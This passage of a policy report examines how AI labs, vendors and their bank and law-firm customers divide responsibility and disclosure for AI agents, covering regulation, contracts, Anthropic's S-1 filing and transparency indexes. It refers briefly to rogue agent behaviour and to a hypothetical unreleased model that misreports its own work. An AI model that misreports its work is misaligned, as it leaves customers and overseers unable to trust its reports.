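The biggest gap is in warning customers about faults. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) found that the Act doesn't require providers of less powerful models and the companies downstream to share information about serious incidents. Labs with the most capable models must report serious incidents, but to the AI Office. OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing rogue behaviour by its agents, PYMNTS reported in September. A lab could therefore report a fault to every regulator that requires it without telling the bank whose agent has the fault.

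The last four rows of the table are risks that no rule clearly assigns.

| Rule or risk | Lab | Vendor | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model for regulators and vendors | None, unless it retrains the model heavily | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Agree in writing what help it will give | Test, document and log the system; report serious incidents | Oversee the system, keep logs, tell the vendor about serious incidents |
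| SB 53 and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act | Publish safety plans; report critical incidents | None | None |
| US bank supervision | Unclear whether examiners can reach it | Submit to examination; tell banks about major disruptions | Remain responsible for the work; check suppliers |
| DORA | Mostly indirect, through contracts | Direct supervision if critical, as FIS is | Keep a register, secure contract rights, plan an exit |
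| Lawyers' professional rules | None | None | Verify the work, protect client information |
| Unassigned: an unreleased model used on live cases | May claim the testing exemption | Duties depend on the product | Usually liable for its own work |
| Unassigned: telling customers about a newly found model fault | Reports to regulators, if at all | May not know | May not know |
| Unassigned: retesting after a model change in ordinary, lower-risk work | No general duty | No general duty | Expected of banks in general terms |
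| Unassigned: an agent that works normally but gives bad advice | Outside most incident rules | Outside most incident rules | Answers to its regulator and its clients |

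## What is disclosed about these partnerships?

Few rules require a lab or vendor to warn a bank about faults, so the bank depends on its vendor for most of what it knows. The vendor can read its contract with the lab and its own test results. The vendor's customers can read their own contracts and whatever else the vendor chooses to disclose. Investors have securities filings, and the public has little more than press releases.

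All four would want to know much the same things: which model the product runs on, when the vendor got access to it, whether each part of the product is finished or still in beta, how the product did in tests, what happens to the data, who pays whom or owns shares in whom, who is responsible for what, and what has gone wrong so far.

### Four announcements

The table applies that checklist to the announcements by FIS, Thomson Reuters and Intapp, and to the one OpenAI published about Intuit.

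| | FIS, May 2026 | Thomson Reuters, August 2026 | Intuit, November 2025 | Intapp, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | Claude, no version | Claude Agent SDK and its own Thomson model, no versions | OpenAI's "frontier models", no names | Claude, no version |
| Date of access to the model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Release stage | In development, general sale due in the second half of 2026 | On general sale in the US | Apps in ChatGPT "soon", no stage for the agents | Planned |
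| Test results | Three measures, no results | None | None | None |
| Data terms | Client data stays in infrastructure FIS controls | None | Intuit's existing safeguards apply | Agents will handle ethical walls; nothing on storage or training |
| Money or shareholdings | None | None | More than $100 million, multi-year | None |
| Division of responsibility | Investigator decides; nothing on losses | Lawyer decides; nothing on losses | Intuit's safeguards apply; nothing on losses | Intapp supplies the industry's rules; nothing on losses |
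| Incidents | None | None | None | None |

None of the four announcements gives a model version, an access date, a test result or any failures. Some of these gaps are understandable. Intapp had only a plan, so it had nothing to test. Thomson Reuters published a benchmark result and a monthly project log elsewhere, and FIS added projections in October. But lawyers used the new CoCounsel on real matters for four months before it went on general sale, so Thomson Reuters must have known a good deal about where it fails.

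FIS and Thomson Reuters both say that a person makes the final decision. These statements don't cover who pays when the decision is wrong, though a bank or law firm could easily read them as settling who is responsible.

FIS also promised that its agent would reach a bank's data without "outside vendor exposure", although Anthropic is itself an outside vendor.

### Why the announcements are so thin

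Under the May 2025 text of OpenAI's Services Agreement, neither side may make a public statement about the relationship or the contract without the other's written permission "in each instance". Each company can therefore veto any part of an announcement. The clause also covers putting the other company's name on a website, so a literal reading would require a vendor to get permission even to list OpenAI on a public page of its suppliers. Many software companies do list it, so OpenAI presumably permits this or doesn't mind.

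The confidentiality clause matters more to customers, because it limits what the vendor may tell them in private. It covers anything that OpenAI marks as confidential or that the vendor should reasonably understand to be confidential. The vendor may share this information with affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need to know it, but a bank that buys the product is normally none of these. If a vendor discovers in an early test that an unreleased model misreports its own work, the vendor probably can't warn the bank without OpenAI's consent. It can disclose what the law requires, so a court or an examiner may get information that the bank can't.

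The same clause covers OpenAI's security audits. A vendor may ask for the latest reports once a year, but they count as OpenAI's confidential information, and a bank would have to get them from OpenAI. OpenAI can alter beta services without notice, so the vendor itself may not know what has changed.

The vendor owns the model's outputs. It can show a bank 300 case files that a released model wrote, with the errors marked, and OpenAI has no obvious grounds under the contract to object.

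### Good reasons for secrecy, and what it costs

If FIS published exactly how its agent distinguishes a busy café's transactions from money laundering, launderers would study the method to avoid detection. An attacker who knows an agent's model version, instructions and permissions can practise an attack on a copy. Prices and system prompts are ordinary trade secrets.

Unreleased models need secrecy for other reasons. The lab may still cancel them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A release can also move share prices, as Fable 5's did, so an early tester could use what it knows to trade illegally.

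None of this justifies keeping a paying customer from learning which model wrote its case files. Nearly all of these dangers come from publication, and a vendor could instead tell its customers in confidence. When it doesn't, each customer has to find out the same things on its own. In the earlier example, a bank needed 375 hours to check 500 old cases on a new model, so 200 banks would need 75,000 hours. A test by the vendor can't replace all of that work, because each bank has its own records and thresholds. But if good results let every bank halve its sample, the banks would save 37,500 hours in total.

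### What Anthropic tells investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it has to file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26, 2026 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. Nearly a third of its 335 pages cover risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little on the risks to anyone other than investors. That description is fair, since an S-1 is meant to inform investors, but a bank's lawyers can still learn more from Anthropic's than from any of the four announcements.

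Anthropic warns investors that agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable claims. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the warning extends to uncertainty about its contract protections. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) had reported the same concern in September. Anthropic's contract with vendors sets firm limits on what it will pay, but it tells investors that such protections may not hold. This is consistent with the contract, which applies the limits only as far as the law permits, but the warning is relevant to a vendor's lawyer.

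According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, Anthropic also says that it may be unable to buy insurance for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. A wrongly closed money-laundering case would be much smaller than such an incident.

Barnes (2026), in *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, also quotes the filing's warning that some of a model's capabilities may emerge only after deployment. Barnes writes as a critic, but the warning matters to any customer offered early access, because customers who accept will be the first to encounter whatever the lab's tests missed.

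### Customers, clouds and bargaining power

Two customers that Anthropic doesn't name each brought in 12 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. On revenue of $4.6 billion, that is about $550 million each. Accounting rules require a company to disclose that such large customers exist, but not to name them. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer exceeded 10 percent of revenue, and the five largest together made up about 25 percent.

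The figures for smaller customers are more useful to a vendor. The research firm Sacra reports from the amended filing that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September. Together they spent $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each. A vendor that pays Anthropic $3 million a year, like the one in the earlier example, is therefore a fairly ordinary large customer and supplies less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's revenue. It will struggle to negotiate a higher liability cap unless it offers something besides money, such as FIS's access to banks.

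Anthropic in turn depends on a few much larger companies. About 48 percent of its revenue in those nine months came through cloud providers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) points out that Amazon and Google sell Claude, invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it, and that Anthropic itself acknowledges possible conflicts of interest. The cloud providers can also see its prices and commercial terms, which its other customers can't. (Reuters has a connection of its own to disclose, since it belongs to Thomson Reuters, which builds on Anthropic's technology.)

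Anthropic had $895.4 billion in contractual commitments when it amended its S-1 on November 2, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The table for these commitments had been blank in every earlier version, including the first public one. The S-1 also covers the data retention rules for Fable, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's help pages are a better source for a bank looking for those rules, but their inclusion in a prospectus suggests that enough customers objected to the rules to affect sales.

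The November 10 update contains some information on Anthropic's connections with legal technology companies, according to Law360's *What Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals About Legal Tech Ties*. A law firm choosing between these companies' products has a reason to read the update.

### Who owns shares in whom

Salesforce, which made Claude the default model for Slack, also owns part of Anthropic. Its investment arm first bought a stake in early 2023 and has joined every funding round since, through at least February 2026, according to Navirum, a consultancy that works with Salesforce's software. Salesforce therefore gains as a shareholder when its customers use more Claude. It also offers other labs' models, which reduces the conflict of interest, but customers deciding whether to keep the default should know about the investment.

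Partners' shareholdings are easy to miss. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as "primarily strategic business partners" but does not name them. US rules require a prospectus to list anyone who holds more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares, so a partner with a smaller stake, or one without votes, may not be on that list.

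The investor's own filings can reveal more. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its quarterly report, cited in Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A company would usually include a smaller stake in the total for all its investments rather than list it separately.

### Why a prospectus is franker than a press release

Anthropic's first confidential draft described "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", but the public version omits the claim. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), by a deal lawyer who compared the drafts, attributes this and similar cuts to the SEC's staff. The attribution is an inference, because the staff's letters were not yet public. No official reviews press releases before publication, so FIS could promise to cut investigations "from hours to minutes"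 before it had any measurements.

US law also protects a listed company such as FIS from many investor lawsuits over its forecasts, if it adds suitable warnings. That protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to list everything that might go wrong.

This is also why a vendor's annual report is unlikely to identify the AI lab it works with. A listed company has to file an ordinary supply contract only if its business substantially depends on that contract, and it may redact terms that are immaterial and that it keeps private. If Intuit spent the whole $100 million from its OpenAI agreement in a single year, that would be about half a percent of its 2025 financial year revenue of about $18.8 billion, well below the level at which investors would expect details. Software companies' annual reports usually include general warnings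 that AI can give wrong answers and that suppliers can fail. A bank can't tell from these warnings which model its agent uses or whether the vendor has a backup model ready.

### Two indexes of transparency

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026 by a team from Cambridge, MIT and other universities, covers what developers disclose about 30 widely used AI agents, 13 of them for business workflows. The team looked for public information on 45 points about each agent, including its design, permissions and safety tests, and asked the developers for corrections. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card written specifically for them, and all four came from AI labs.

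Companies may have run many of the missing tests, since the index counts only what they publish. It also covers only general-purpose agents, not specialist ones such as FIS's. But nearly all the agents in it from companies other than the labs ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so their makers, much like industry software vendors, can cite the model's system card and publish nothing about what they built on it.

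The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford, scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build a model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had made the questions harder. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. The last of these matters most to vendors' customers. A lab may know that thousands of companies use a model for compliance work and which complaints recur, but a bank can't look this up. The score also weights very different questions equally, so a company could score 95 and still omit the one fact a particular bank needs.

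### Partners' praise

The four announcements contain nine quotations from named people. Eight are from executives of the companies making the deals. The ninth is from Jennifer Eng of the law firm Polsinelli, who calls CoCounsel the first tool to take her from a complex legal question to "a defensible draft". Thomson Reuters doesn't disclose how it chose her, whether her firm had early access, or whether the firm pays the normal price. She may well be a satisfied customer paying full price.

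Similarly, FIS's announcement describes Anthropic's engineering programme as open to a "select group" of companies but does not explain how Anthropic selects them or what they pay.

Labs also quote early testers when they release a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Suppose 30 companies test a model, and 12 find it better than the old one while 18 notice no difference. If the lab publishes ten of the favourable comments, its launch page looks the same as it would if all 30 had found the model better. The lab could fix this with one sentence saying how many companies tested the model, how it chose the ones it quotes, and whether they got free use or a discount.

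US advertising guidance asks companies to disclose a connection with an endorser if people wouldn't expect it and it would affect how they judge the endorsement. Payment and shares clearly count. Early access is less certain, though a vendor that hopes to get the next model early has an obvious reason to speak well of the current one. Harvey's commercial ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic are a clearer reason to attach a disclosure to its praise for labs' models.

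### A workable minimum for customers

Vendors could give customers most of what they need by adding to documents they already produce. EU data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a client to tell the client before it adds or replaces a subcontractor, so that the client can object. Many vendors do this with a public list of subprocessors, the companies that handle the data for them. An entry such as "Anthropic, AI model provider, United States" wouldn't show a move from Opus to Fable, which can mean that a copy of the data is kept for 30 days. Vendors could add the model version and the retention period in one more line.

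Change notices also exist, such as the one GitHub gave before it removed models from Copilot. A vendor could report test results in a two-page document about its own agent, modeled on AI developers' system cards.

| Item | Who can usually find out now | What each customer should get |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | The vendor; customers if they ask | Every model and version in use, including fallbacks |
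| Date of access | The vendor and the lab | How long the vendor has tested the current version |
| Release stage | Everyone for the vendor's product; the vendor for the lab's services | The stage of each part, with any beta service marked |
| Test results | The vendor; the public for the bare model | Number and type of cases, errors found, date and model version |
| Data terms | The vendor; the lab's standard terms are public | Who stores the data, for how long, and whether anyone may train on it |
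| Money or shareholdings | The two companies; investors if the sums are large | Any shareholding between vendor and lab, and any payment for recommending a model |
| Division of responsibility | Each party for its own contract | Who fixes, reports and pays for each kind of failure |
| Incidents | The lab or the vendor, whichever finds the fault | Prompt notice of faults that could affect the customer's work |

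The list leaves out prices, system prompts and the vendor's contract with the lab. A vendor could put the first few rows on a public page and send the rest to customers under a confidentiality agreement. Small vendors need nearly all of this information to run the product, even if they object to the work of providing it.

A vendor that frequently changes models has a better objection, because customers would soon ignore weekly notices. It could keep the list current online and send a notice only when it switches labs, the data terms change, or a new version does worse on the vendor's tests. Charles Radclyffe, who runs the software company EA Global AI, told ITPro that buyers should also ask what notice they will get before a major model change and what happens if one of their supplier's key relationships breaks down. In a poll of 500 US executives cited in the same article, 47 percent said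 their companies would stop working properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service.

The row on incidents is the hardest to fill, because the vendor may know about a fault only through information that the lab treats as confidential. The vendor's contract with the lab needs to let it tell customers about any fault that could affect their work. The best time to ask for this permission is before the vendor joins an early-access test, while the lab still wants it as a tester.
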